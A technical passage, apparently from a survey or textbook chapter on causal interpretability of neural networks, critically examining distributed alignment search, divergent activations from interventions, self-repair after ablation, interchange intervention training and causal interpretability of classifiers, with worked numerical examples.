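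Nobody would propose that rule, so its parasite is harmless. The carried one in addition is a more realistic case, because the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had proposed it as a plausible variable. On this hypothesis, a model adds the units digits and the tens digits separately, records whether the units add up to more than 9, and if so adds one to the tens. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81.

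As in the benchmark, plain rotations did not align this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of such sums right. The enlarged map did align it, with its best result in layer 20. A researcher could easily have concluded that Llama has a carry variable that rotations were slightly too simple to find.

Sutter and colleagues tested this conclusion by keeping the same inputs and layer but training the map to produce a different change. The swap had to add or subtract $n$ instead of 10, where $n$ ranged from 1 to 9. With $n = 7$, for example, removing the carry should change 91 to 84. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every $n$. No sensible method of addition carries a 7, so a high score for 10 from this map is not evidence of a carry variable. But a real carry variable would also have passed the test for 10, so this control doesn't show by itself that the one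 they found is a parasite.

Testing on new words doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained the map to make the subject's topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On sentences whose nouns and adjectives were all absent from the map's training data, swapping the topic raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other about 37-fold. Testing on new names had exposed the flexible maps that fitted untrained networks, but a parasite can generalise because it combines the model's distinction between topics such as concerts and breakfasts with a direction that controls its verdict, and both of these generalise.

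### Whether the model needs the subspace

A plot of the map's two coordinates shows more than an accuracy score does. The researchers took points across the whole plane, moved a randomly chosen test prompt to each one and recorded how the output changed. In the false agreement task, masculine and feminine subjects separated cleanly along one diagonal, but the verb changed from singular to plural only along the other. The plot for the carry had the same structure, with the original sums in an area where the answer stayed the same and areas on either side where it rose or fell by 10.

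For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement between subject and verb, which Pythia does use. There, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. This is evidence that the pattern in the other two plots didn't come from the map or the plotting method, but it is only one faithful example. The angle between the diagonals may also mislead, because the enlarged map can stretch the plane and change angles. A safer criterion is whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that matches their class, because stretching doesn't affect that.

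These swaps all test control, meaning whether setting the subspace changes the output. To test necessity, one removes the subspace and checks whether the model still does the task. Sutter and colleagues did this by removing the two dimensions that the map had identified for the carry and having Llama complete the sums.

| Removed from layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
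| The two-dimensional carry subspace | 98.8% |
| A random two-dimensional subspace (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The drop of 0.3 points is slightly larger than we would expect from random removal, but far smaller than we would expect from losing the carry. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of such sums involve a carry, so a model that always left it out would get only about 55% right. Llama can evidently add without this subspace, even though intervening on it is enough to change the model's answers.

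Feucht and colleagues' work on the same model suggests one reason a carry might be hard to find there. In their experiments, Llama had already computed the sum by layer 18, so it may no longer need a separate carry by layer 20. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different prompts. Sutter and colleagues also point out that finding a parasite doesn't rule out the real variable, which the model might store in a non-linear form.

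A necessity test is more convincing when the deletion does no damage than when it does. In the gender example, deleting both coordinates would disrupt the choice of verb because the model uses number, but this would not show that gender controls the verb. To test that claim, we would have to delete gender alone and see whether the verb changes. The researchers could not run their ablation on the false agreement task because Pythia doesn't follow the false rule, so there was no performance for the ablation to reduce.

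Language models can compensate for a missing component, so Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the small drop in accuracy after the ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't normally use the subspace.

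## Unnatural activations and compensating components

An interchange intervention combines activations from two inputs, sometimes producing a combination that no single input would produce. Such combinations caused all six failures of the conjunction network with two small weights. That network was never wrong on an ordinary input, so it is debatable how much the failures should count against it.

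### How a swap leaves the natural range

Suppose a layer has two activations whose values, over all possible inputs, fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both inside the disc, about 0.91 from the centre. If we keep the second coordinate of (0.1, 0.9) and take the first from (0.9, 0.1), we get (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the disc, about 1.27 from the centre. The worst case combines (1, 0) with (0, 1) to give (1, 1), at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$.

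Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between natural activations can produce unnatural ones for almost any shape of the natural set. Swaps always stay within a set only if each coordinate's values occur in every combination with the values of the others. Among convex sets, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Changing the axes can therefore help. For example, if the natural activations fill a tilted rectangle, swaps along its sides never leave it. DAS could find those directions, but its usual training objective depends only on whether the output is right.

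The proposition shows that some swaps produce activations outside the natural range, but not how many do or how far outside they fall. Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping with Boundless DAS. They measured how far, on average, the altered activations would have to move to match a natural sample. With all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural samples. Divergence therefore occurs with more than one technique, though three methods are too few to establish how common it is across the field. Grant and colleagues also say that divergence doesn't by itself make a method's conclusions wrong.

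### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Unnatural activations can be harmless, as in Network A, the adder in which L2 = x, L3 = x + y and the output is L1 + L3. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (9, 9, 6), replacing L3 with its source value sets it to 18 and leaves L2 at 1. No single-digit y produces that pair. But L2 has no effect on the output, which is 18 + 5 = 23, as the high-level model predicts.

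Grant and colleagues generalise this to any change $v$ that leaves the output of a computation $\psi$ the same, so that $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for every natural activation $x$ under consideration. Such a change is harmless to claims about what $\psi$ computes as a whole, but it may still matter to a claim about a step inside $\psi$, because two intermediate changes could cancel before the output.

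Divergence is pernicious when it produces its effect through a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. They illustrate this with a network that has four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, followed by three units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

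The network chooses class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activation patterns. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
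| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the addition: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the addition: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention works every time, but in one case only through $u_3$, which is inactive on all four natural patterns. A researcher who looked only at the output would have no reason to suspect this.

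The active $u_3$ can also change the network's output in other contexts. Suppose an extended version of the network has a third class, C, with the score $u_3 + v - 1$, where $v$ depends on the context. With $u_3$ at 0.5, the network switches from A to C once $v$ exceeds 0.75. On natural inputs, where $u_3$ is zero, it switches only once $v$ exceeds 1.25. An intervention that looks successful in the tested contexts may therefore have side effects in others. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes and acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

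They suggest moving the altered activations towards the natural ones, and note that the switch to class A then disappears. This is weaker evidence of a hidden pathway than it seems, because the correction moves both altered patterns to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A patterns, which the network assigns to class B. The correction therefore cancels the effect that passed through $u_1$, an ordinary unit, as well as the one that passed through $u_3$. It also replaces one unnatural activation with another. Recording which units become active would directly distinguish an effect through $u_1$ from one through $u_3$.

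### Measuring and reducing the distance

One practical check is to measure how far an altered activation lies from ordinary ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score responses during language-model training, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}$$

Here $a$ is the altered activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations from ordinary runs. The formula measures distance in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between activations. The library flags any activation with $D$ above 2. It labels a flagged activation harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original score difference between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise.

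A threshold of 2 is sensible for a single activation, since about 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within two standard deviations of the mean, but typical distances grow with the number of dimensions. The models in Nadaf's experiments have 4,096 activations at each position. If these followed a normal distribution, a typical activation vector would have a $D$ of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. A threshold of 2 would therefore flag nearly every ordinary vector, while a threshold of about 65.6 would let 99% of them through. Setting the threshold from ordinary activations that were not used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would be safer still, because real activations may not follow a normal distribution. If they form a ring, for instance, the centre has a distance of zero even though no input produces it.

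The 10% rule may also label good evidence pernicious, because we expect a successful intervention on an important component to have a large effect. It may label a dormant change harmless, because the change has little effect in the context tested. Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test, which isolates the part of the altered activation that departs from its natural neighbours, adds that part to many ordinary activations, and checks whether the output changes. They warn that this test can also miss dormant changes.

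Researchers can also discourage divergence while they search for an alignment. If a swap should leave one variable with the value $u$ and another with $w$, Grant and colleagues average the activations from ordinary inputs that have those values, then penalise swapped activations that are far from this average. When they used Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties of this kind reduced divergence without reducing IIA.

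The numerical results were clearer in a small network trained on artificial data with ten classes. In that network, a version of the penalty applied only to the directions that carried the variables could completely replace the usual training signal.

| Training signal | Distance from natural activations | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| The right output after a swap | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Closeness to natural activations | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

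Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes absent from their training data. Over 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on such classes. However, the runs used different training signals, which could have affected both divergence and IIA, so this doesn't establish that divergence caused the lower IIA. The penalty also requires ordinary inputs with the right combination of values. The dataset for the 7-billion-parameter model contained few of these, so the researchers had to generate more. They say reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but cannot rule them out.

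### Do unnatural states disqualify a result?

In interventionist theories of causation, developed by the philosopher James Woodward and others, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention need not occur naturally. A drug trial can give patients a dose that no human body would produce and still provide evidence of what the drug does. Interventions on a network can also create unnatural states, since they set an activation regardless of its parents' values. On this view, we cannot dismiss a result merely because no input would have produced the state the researcher created.

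The objection is that researchers usually want to know why a network behaves as it does on ordinary inputs, and an unnatural state may set off a mechanism that plays no part in that. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output depends on whether $y$ is positive:

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On every natural input $h_1 = h_2$, so these two activations cancel and the decision depends on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Suppose the base has activations (1, 1, 1, 1), where $y = 1$, and the source has (3, 3, −1, −1), where $y = -1$. Replacing only the base's $h_2$ with the source's gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ becomes −1. This matches the source's output, as it would if $h_2$ carried the variable that determines $y$.

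An interventionist is right that $h_2$ affects $y$ when the other activations stay fixed, but the critic is also right that differences in $h_2$ never explain why the network treats two ordinary inputs differently. Swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1, which supports the critic's claim. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

Similarly, the conjunction network's failures refute the claim that $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry $a$ and $b$ as two independently settable variables, because that claim covers every combination of their values. The failures are still compatible with the network computing "$a$ and $b$" on its four possible inputs. Whether an unnatural state is a fair test therefore depends on whether the hypothesis makes a prediction about it.

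### When later components compensate

If ablating a component barely changes the output, the component may be unused, or later components may have made up for its loss. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* illustrates compensation with a toy model in which $x = u$ and the output is $x + f$. The backup $f$ is 0 when $x$ equals $u$, and otherwise it is $u$. If $u$ is 5, $x$ normally supplies the whole output of 5. Ablating $x$ by setting it to 0 raises $f$ to 5, so the output doesn't change even though $x$ had supplied all of it.

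The researchers looked for this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For each layer, they compared the direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token, which is the token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

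In the examples they examined, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, caused the compensation, but this model had been trained without it.

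Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect was limited to whole layers and factual prompts. They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text, and did this in several families of models. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

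For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing its contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the contribution removed, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair does not involve any backup component. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's contribution often shortens the vector, which makes everything that remains count for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

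$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. They examined one head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's activations with ones from other text, on 99% when they used the average and on 100% when they used zeros.

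A gap between direct and total effects can have causes other than self-repair. In one of Nadaf's examples, the last feed-forward layer added 5.60 units to the difference in score between two responses, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes such gaps to parallel routes that compensate, but that can't explain this one, because only a normalisation step comes between the last layer and the score. The cause may be the swap itself, which copies activations only up to the length that the two sequences share. If the preferred response is longer, its final token, where the score is computed, keeps its original activations.

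### Backup or constant opposition?

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They say the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component, and the ablation only leaves them with less to oppose.

They tested this on four language models judging whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of only removing the core's signal, they varied it on a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value on the paired statement and 0 is halfway between. If a backup switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay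 flat and then jump. If it constantly opposes the core, its contribution should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and a negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the core. Of the 81 directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two new values fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the heads before them.

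This is good evidence against a sudden backup in these cases, but it doesn't settle the general question, because most of the results come from one task and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so how much each mechanism contributes may depend on the task or on how researchers measure it.

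The scale also shows that an ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, can push the neuron far from its natural activations without removing its information. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. The midpoint is 5, so the neuron's value on the true statement is $5 + \lambda$. Setting it to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -5$, far beyond the false statement's value at $\lambda = -1$. On the false statement the direction is reversed, so zero corresponds to $\lambda = 5$, which makes the signal for "false" five times as strong.

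When researchers removed the proposed carry subspace from Llama, they measured accuracy, which stays the same as long as the right answer remains the most likely one. Even partial compensation could therefore have hidden an effect. Measuring the change in logits would be more sensitive.

A researcher can prevent compensation by ablating a component while holding later components at their normal values. In the toy model, setting $x$ to 0 and keeping $f$ at 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, which shows how much $x$ contributed. But the model never produces this combination by itself when $u$ is 5, so anyone who rejects all unnatural states would have to reject this measurement too.

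## Training a network to follow a given causal model

Post-hoc methods don't change a network's weights, so a researcher whose hypothesis fails can only try another hypothesis or another alignment. Interchange intervention training (IIT) keeps the hypothesis and the alignment fixed and changes the weights until the network behaves as the hypothesis predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced IIT to make networks easier to interpret and to give them knowledge that their training data lack.

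### How the training works

1. Write a high-level model and pair a variable $V$ with a set of activations $A$.
2. Pick a base and a source input, and perform the matching interchange intervention in both models.
3. Take the high-level model's output as the label and measure how far the network's output is from it.
4. Trace the error backwards and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Repeat with other pairs, usually alongside ordinary training on unmodified inputs.

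With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,\,s\,\in I}\text{Loss}\Big(H_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{A\leftarrow A(s)}(b)\Big)$$

DAS uses the same kind of label but adjusts the directions it swaps and leaves $\theta$ alone.

In step 4, the error travels back from the output as in ordinary training until it reaches the swap, where it splits. One part goes through the inserted activations into the source run, and the other through the remaining activations into the base run. A weight below the swap that contributed to both runs therefore receives a correction from each.

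### One update to the conjunction network

The conjunction network with two small weights of 0.05 failed six of its interchange interventions. In one, the base was (false, true) and $h_1$ came from the source (true, false). The high-level model returned "true", but the network's total was 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, below its threshold of 1.

We can write the threshold as a bias of −1, so that the network outputs "true" when its score is above zero. The score is −0.05, which the standard logistic formula converts into a probability of 0.4875 for "true". The label is 1, so the error is 0.5125. The published weights after the update match a learning rate of 0.1, so each weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5125 = 0.05125 times its input.

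| | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a to h1 | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| Weight from b to h2 | 0.50 | 0.5512 |
| The two small weights | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output weights on h1 and h2 | 1 and 1 | 1.0231 and 1.0256 |
| Bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

The correction to the first weight came through the source run, where $a$ was true, and the correction to the second came through the base run, where $b$ was true. The small weights had acted on zeros, so they did not change. Repeating the swap now gives

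$$1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.129$$

The score is positive, so the network answers "true". The other five failures also disappear, and IIA rises from 81.25% to 100%. On the four ordinary inputs, the scores are 0.232 for (true, true) and −0.385, −0.332 and −0.949 for the rest, so the network's answers are unchanged. One pair was enough to fix all six failures because the update lowered the threshold that their totals had failed to exceed.

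### What a loss of zero guarantees

If the loss in the formula reaches zero, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. This is because no term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero. As long as the loss function is zero only when the two outputs agree, the network and the high-level model agree on every intervention in the sum, as abstraction requires.

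The guarantee covers only the interventions in the sum. For a large network, researchers train on a sample of pairs, and a low loss on that sample does not prove that the network follows the causal model on the other pairs. The sum also includes only interventions on one variable at a time, so the guarantee does not cover interventions that set several variables from different sources.

In practice the loss does not reach zero. The experiments use cross-entropy, which approaches zero only as the probability the network gives the right answer approaches 1. The repaired conjunction network has an IIA of 100%, but on the swap above it gives "true" a probability of only 0.53, for a loss of 0.63. A network can therefore satisfy the high-level model without a loss of zero, and the usual evidence that training has worked is a high IIA on new pairs.

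### Three experiments from 2022

The paper that introduced IIT tests it on three tasks, each with test data that differed systematically from the training data, and compares it with two other ways of using the same high-level model. In multi-task training, a linear classifier learns to read the variable from the aligned activations, and both the classifier and the network are updated to reduce the classifier's errors. This amounts to training the network to satisfy a probe. Data augmentation combines parts of two inputs into a new input and uses the high-level model to label it.

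The first task, MNIST pointer-value retrieval, shows four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit points to the answer. A pointer of 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The high-level model has one variable for each digit, and each variable is paired with the matching quarter of an early layer in ResNet18, an image network. The training data had no 1, 2 or 3 in the top right and left out other digits from the two bottom positions. The table gives percentages.

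| Training | Accuracy, training data | Accuracy, test data | IIA, training data | IIA, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

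Multi-task training made each digit readable in the right place but did not improve the test score. IIT raised the score to 93.93%, but the last row shows that this depended on swaps between positions, such as copying the activations for a 2 from the bottom left to the top right. These swaps teach the network that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears. Data augmentation teaches the same thing by moving pieces of the images, and it scored only three points lower than IIT. Most of the gain on this task therefore seems to come from the added knowledge, and a smaller part from inserting it inside the network.

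In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and a map of a grid, then outputs the actions that take an agent to the right object. The high-level model extracts the object's size, colour and shape from the command, finds the object, and calculates its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. Each test set contained a different kind of example left out of training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, or routes of more than ten actions. The scores are the percentage of action sequences that were exactly right, averaged over three runs.

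| Training | New colour combination | New size combination | New direction | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98 | 41.67 | 0.00 | 5.72 |
| Multi-task | 76.91 | 39.46 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
| IIT | 74.12 | 65.65 | 0.26 | 10.20 |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37 | 74.84 | 14.72 | 25.82 |

IIT helped most with new sizes. The combined method performed best on every test, but it still failed on about three-quarters of the longer routes, and its IIA there was only 8.49%, so the network had not learned a procedure that worked for all distances. The choice of alignment also strongly affected the results, so a poor score may reflect where in the network the researchers tried to put a variable.

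The third task was MQNLI, the sentence-pair task on which ordinary BERT had shown partial signs of a tree-like algorithm. The high-level model had a single variable, the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, including their objects. When the researchers paired this variable with activations in layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced perfect accuracy, but very low IIA. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that IIT adds something other than accuracy, because the two networks answered equally well but differed in whether the proposed variable controlled their answers.

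### The algorithm has to come first

A researcher can use IIT only if she already knows what the network should compute. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* objects to labels from a high-level model because they limit a method to tasks with a full algorithmic specification. This somewhat overstates what IIT requires, since the MQNLI experiment specified one intermediate variable but not how BERT should compute its value. In the digit task, the high-level model could not recognize handwritten digits and took them from the dataset's labels instead. But the researcher must know the right output after every swap.

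Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, applied the method to a problem where such knowledge exists but is complicated. They trained networks to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. Their high-level model was a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some preclinical trials. The simulator tracks 13 quantities, such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver, and they paired each quantity with its own module in the network. Such a network could be light enough to run on an insulin pump, and it needs fewer measurements of each patient than the simulator.

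The simulator advances in small time steps, while the network makes its prediction in one step. Compressing the simulator's steps into one created two causal loops, which Esponera and Cinà removed by deleting terms from the equations. Over ten runs with this amended simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at all four time points, but the ranges overlapped and the sample was too small for a significance test. With the original equations, none of the four network designs they tried improved on every measure at every time point.

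At 60 minutes, their best network for the original simulator had a mean squared error of 1,340, a typical error of about 37 mg/dL. An earlier model that also used expert knowledge had a mean squared error of 509, or about 23 mg/dL, although on fewer and less varied simulated patients. The stronger argument for IIT here is that it helps locate the network's errors. The loss has a separate term for each quantity, and these terms showed that the network had most trouble with glucose in the blood and tissues, where the equations are most complicated.

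Esponera and Cinà point out that IIT will train a network to follow a mistaken causal model just as readily as a correct one. Their amended simulator illustrates the risk because it omits terms from feedback loops that matter in real patients. They tested only on simulated patients, so the experiment could not show how much harm the omission would do.

Other researchers want to avoid writing the causal model by hand. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) proposes a network whose training measures how much of an effect passes through each concept, without a prescribed algorithm. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), the network must predict the effects of interventions on its own parts without being told which parts are critical or redundant. Neither method directly replaces IIT, because neither specifies an algorithm for the network to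 follow.

### Routes outside the alignment

IIT swaps only activations that the alignment pairs with a variable, so the rest of the network may still take part in the computation. Suppose the high-level model computes $V = 3x$ and returns $V + 2$. A network could have three neurons,

$$h_1 = 3x, \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad h_3 = 2 - x$$

and output their sum. If we pair $V$ with $h_1$, every interchange intervention succeeds. With $x = 1$ on the base and $x = 4$ on the source, swapping $h_1$ gives 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, as the high-level model predicts. But $h_2$ and $h_3$ are not idle. Swapping $h_2$ alone changes the output from 5 to 8, although the high-level model assigns it no role.

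*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) found that IIT left such effects in real transformers. Its remedy, strict IIT, also swaps an unaligned part of the network and adds a second penalty if the output is not the correct answer for the base input. In the example, this would penalise the network for relying on $h_2$ and $h_3$. An unaligned part may still add a constant to the output, and the penalty doesn't constrain what that part does on inputs outside the task.

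Gupta and colleagues needed this stricter control because they wanted networks whose circuits were known. Researchers who look for circuits in ordinary networks can't check their results, because they don't know the true circuit. A tool called Tracr can convert a short program directly into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, so these networks are a poor test of methods meant for trained ones. Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to train more realistic networks to follow 85 Tracr programs, plus one to follow a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They trained the main 16 networks until each passed every aligned and unaligned swap on the validation data.

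They then used those 16 networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which searches by ablation, clearly beat subnetwork probing when both had to select nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier work had left this comparison unclear. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of swaps from gradients, did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients came close to ACDC. These results are more informative than agreement with a circuit found by hand. They may still overstate how well the methods work on ordinary language models, because strict IIT gives each step its own component and each network has only one task. An ordinary model may spread one step over many components and use each component for many steps.

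### Which network the result explains

After the update, the high-level model correctly describes the repaired conjunction network, but still not the original. Similarly, the near-perfect IIA on MQNLI describes a version of BERT that researchers had trained to have that structure, and is not evidence that ordinary BERT has it. This matters to someone trying to explain why an existing model behaves as it does, but not to someone who can deploy the trained network instead.

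Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, try to use IIT without altering the model they want to explain, a classifier for images combined with text that might judge whether a meme is offensive. They keep the classifier frozen and train a separate explainer. A small language model in the explainer turns the classifier's encoding of an input into a sentence, and further components convert the language model's output into the input for a copy of the classifier's final layers. In each training step, they swap the same randomly chosen 20% of neurons in the original layers and the copy, and train the copy to match the original's output.

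To test the explainer, they altered encodings so that the classifier changed its verdict and checked whether the explainer's verdict changed too. They combined this result with how often the explainer gave a usable answer. CAuSE beat two versions trained without IIT in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. In one case, a classifier said that a photograph showed a storm and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white", which suggests that the classifier used a shortcut.

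The claim that these sentences are causally faithful is harder to accept. The proof assumes that the explainer passes the classifier's encoding to the copied layers unchanged. If it does, a copy with the same weights will agree with the original whatever the sentence says. The matching swaps are therefore evidence about the copy, but they don't show whether the sentences describe the classifier's reasons. We could test the explanation of the storm directly by showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

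### What-if questions about the world

People also ask what a classifier would have decided if something in the world had been different. In *From Black-box to Causal-box* (NeurIPS 2025), Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim ask whether a classifier that labels faces in photographs as attractive or not would have given the same verdict if the person had not been smiling.

They call a type of model causally interpretable for a question if any two models of that type that agree on all the observational data also give the same answer to the question. The data here are the features of each face, the photographs and the classifier's predictions. They prove that black-box models, which predict directly from the image, are not causally interpretable for any question about the features. For example, suppose that people in the data smile exactly when they are at a party. A classifier that responds to the smile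 and one that responds to the party decorations would make the same predictions on every photograph in the data, but their predictions would differ for a person at a party who didn't smile.

A model that predicts from named features instead of pixels may have the same problem. Let $W$ be the features that the question changes, $T$ the features that the classifier uses, and $ND(W)$ the features that $W$ does not affect, directly or indirectly. The model is causally interpretable for the question if and only if

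$$T \subseteq W \cup ND(W)$$

The classifier must not use any feature that the change affects, apart from the changed features themselves. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so a classifier that uses cheekbones fails this condition for a question about smiling. Suppose it predicts "attractive" if a person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and the photograph shows both. Without the smile, the prediction depends on whether the cheekbones would still have been high. Hwang and colleagues describe two causal models of faces that fit the same data but imply different chances of this, 30% under one (the paper prints 0.2) and 50% under the other.

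If the classifier uses only smiling and gender, the answer is unique and easy to calculate. We read both features from the photograph, change "smiling" to "not smiling", keep gender as it is, and run the classifier. This requires knowing what smiling affects, but not the full causal structure of faces.

The drawback is that the classifier has to ignore useful information. Hwang and colleagues prove that there is always a single largest set of permitted features, and that this set can only stay the same or shrink as we add questions. They tested this on 60,000 images of coloured digits in which high digits usually came with a bar at the top. The label depended on the digit, the colour and the bar, with some random noise. The classifier that used all three features was the most accurate, but its estimates of what would happen if the digit changed were badly wrong. When the classifier left out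 the bar, which depends on the digit, its estimates matched the truth. Given how the images were generated, no classifier could exceed 90% accuracy with all three features, about 85% with digit and colour, or about 69% with the digit alone. For questions about changing the colour, the classifier can use all three features, because the colour affects neither of the others.

Hwang and colleagues' second experiment used photographs of celebrities. A classifier based on smiling and gender consistently rated people as more attractive if they smiled, while classifiers that also used cheekbones or an open mouth often did not. They note that the first result agrees with common sense. This agreement is weak support, because nobody can observe the true answer and a linear classifier with two features will move every face's score in the same direction when one feature changes.

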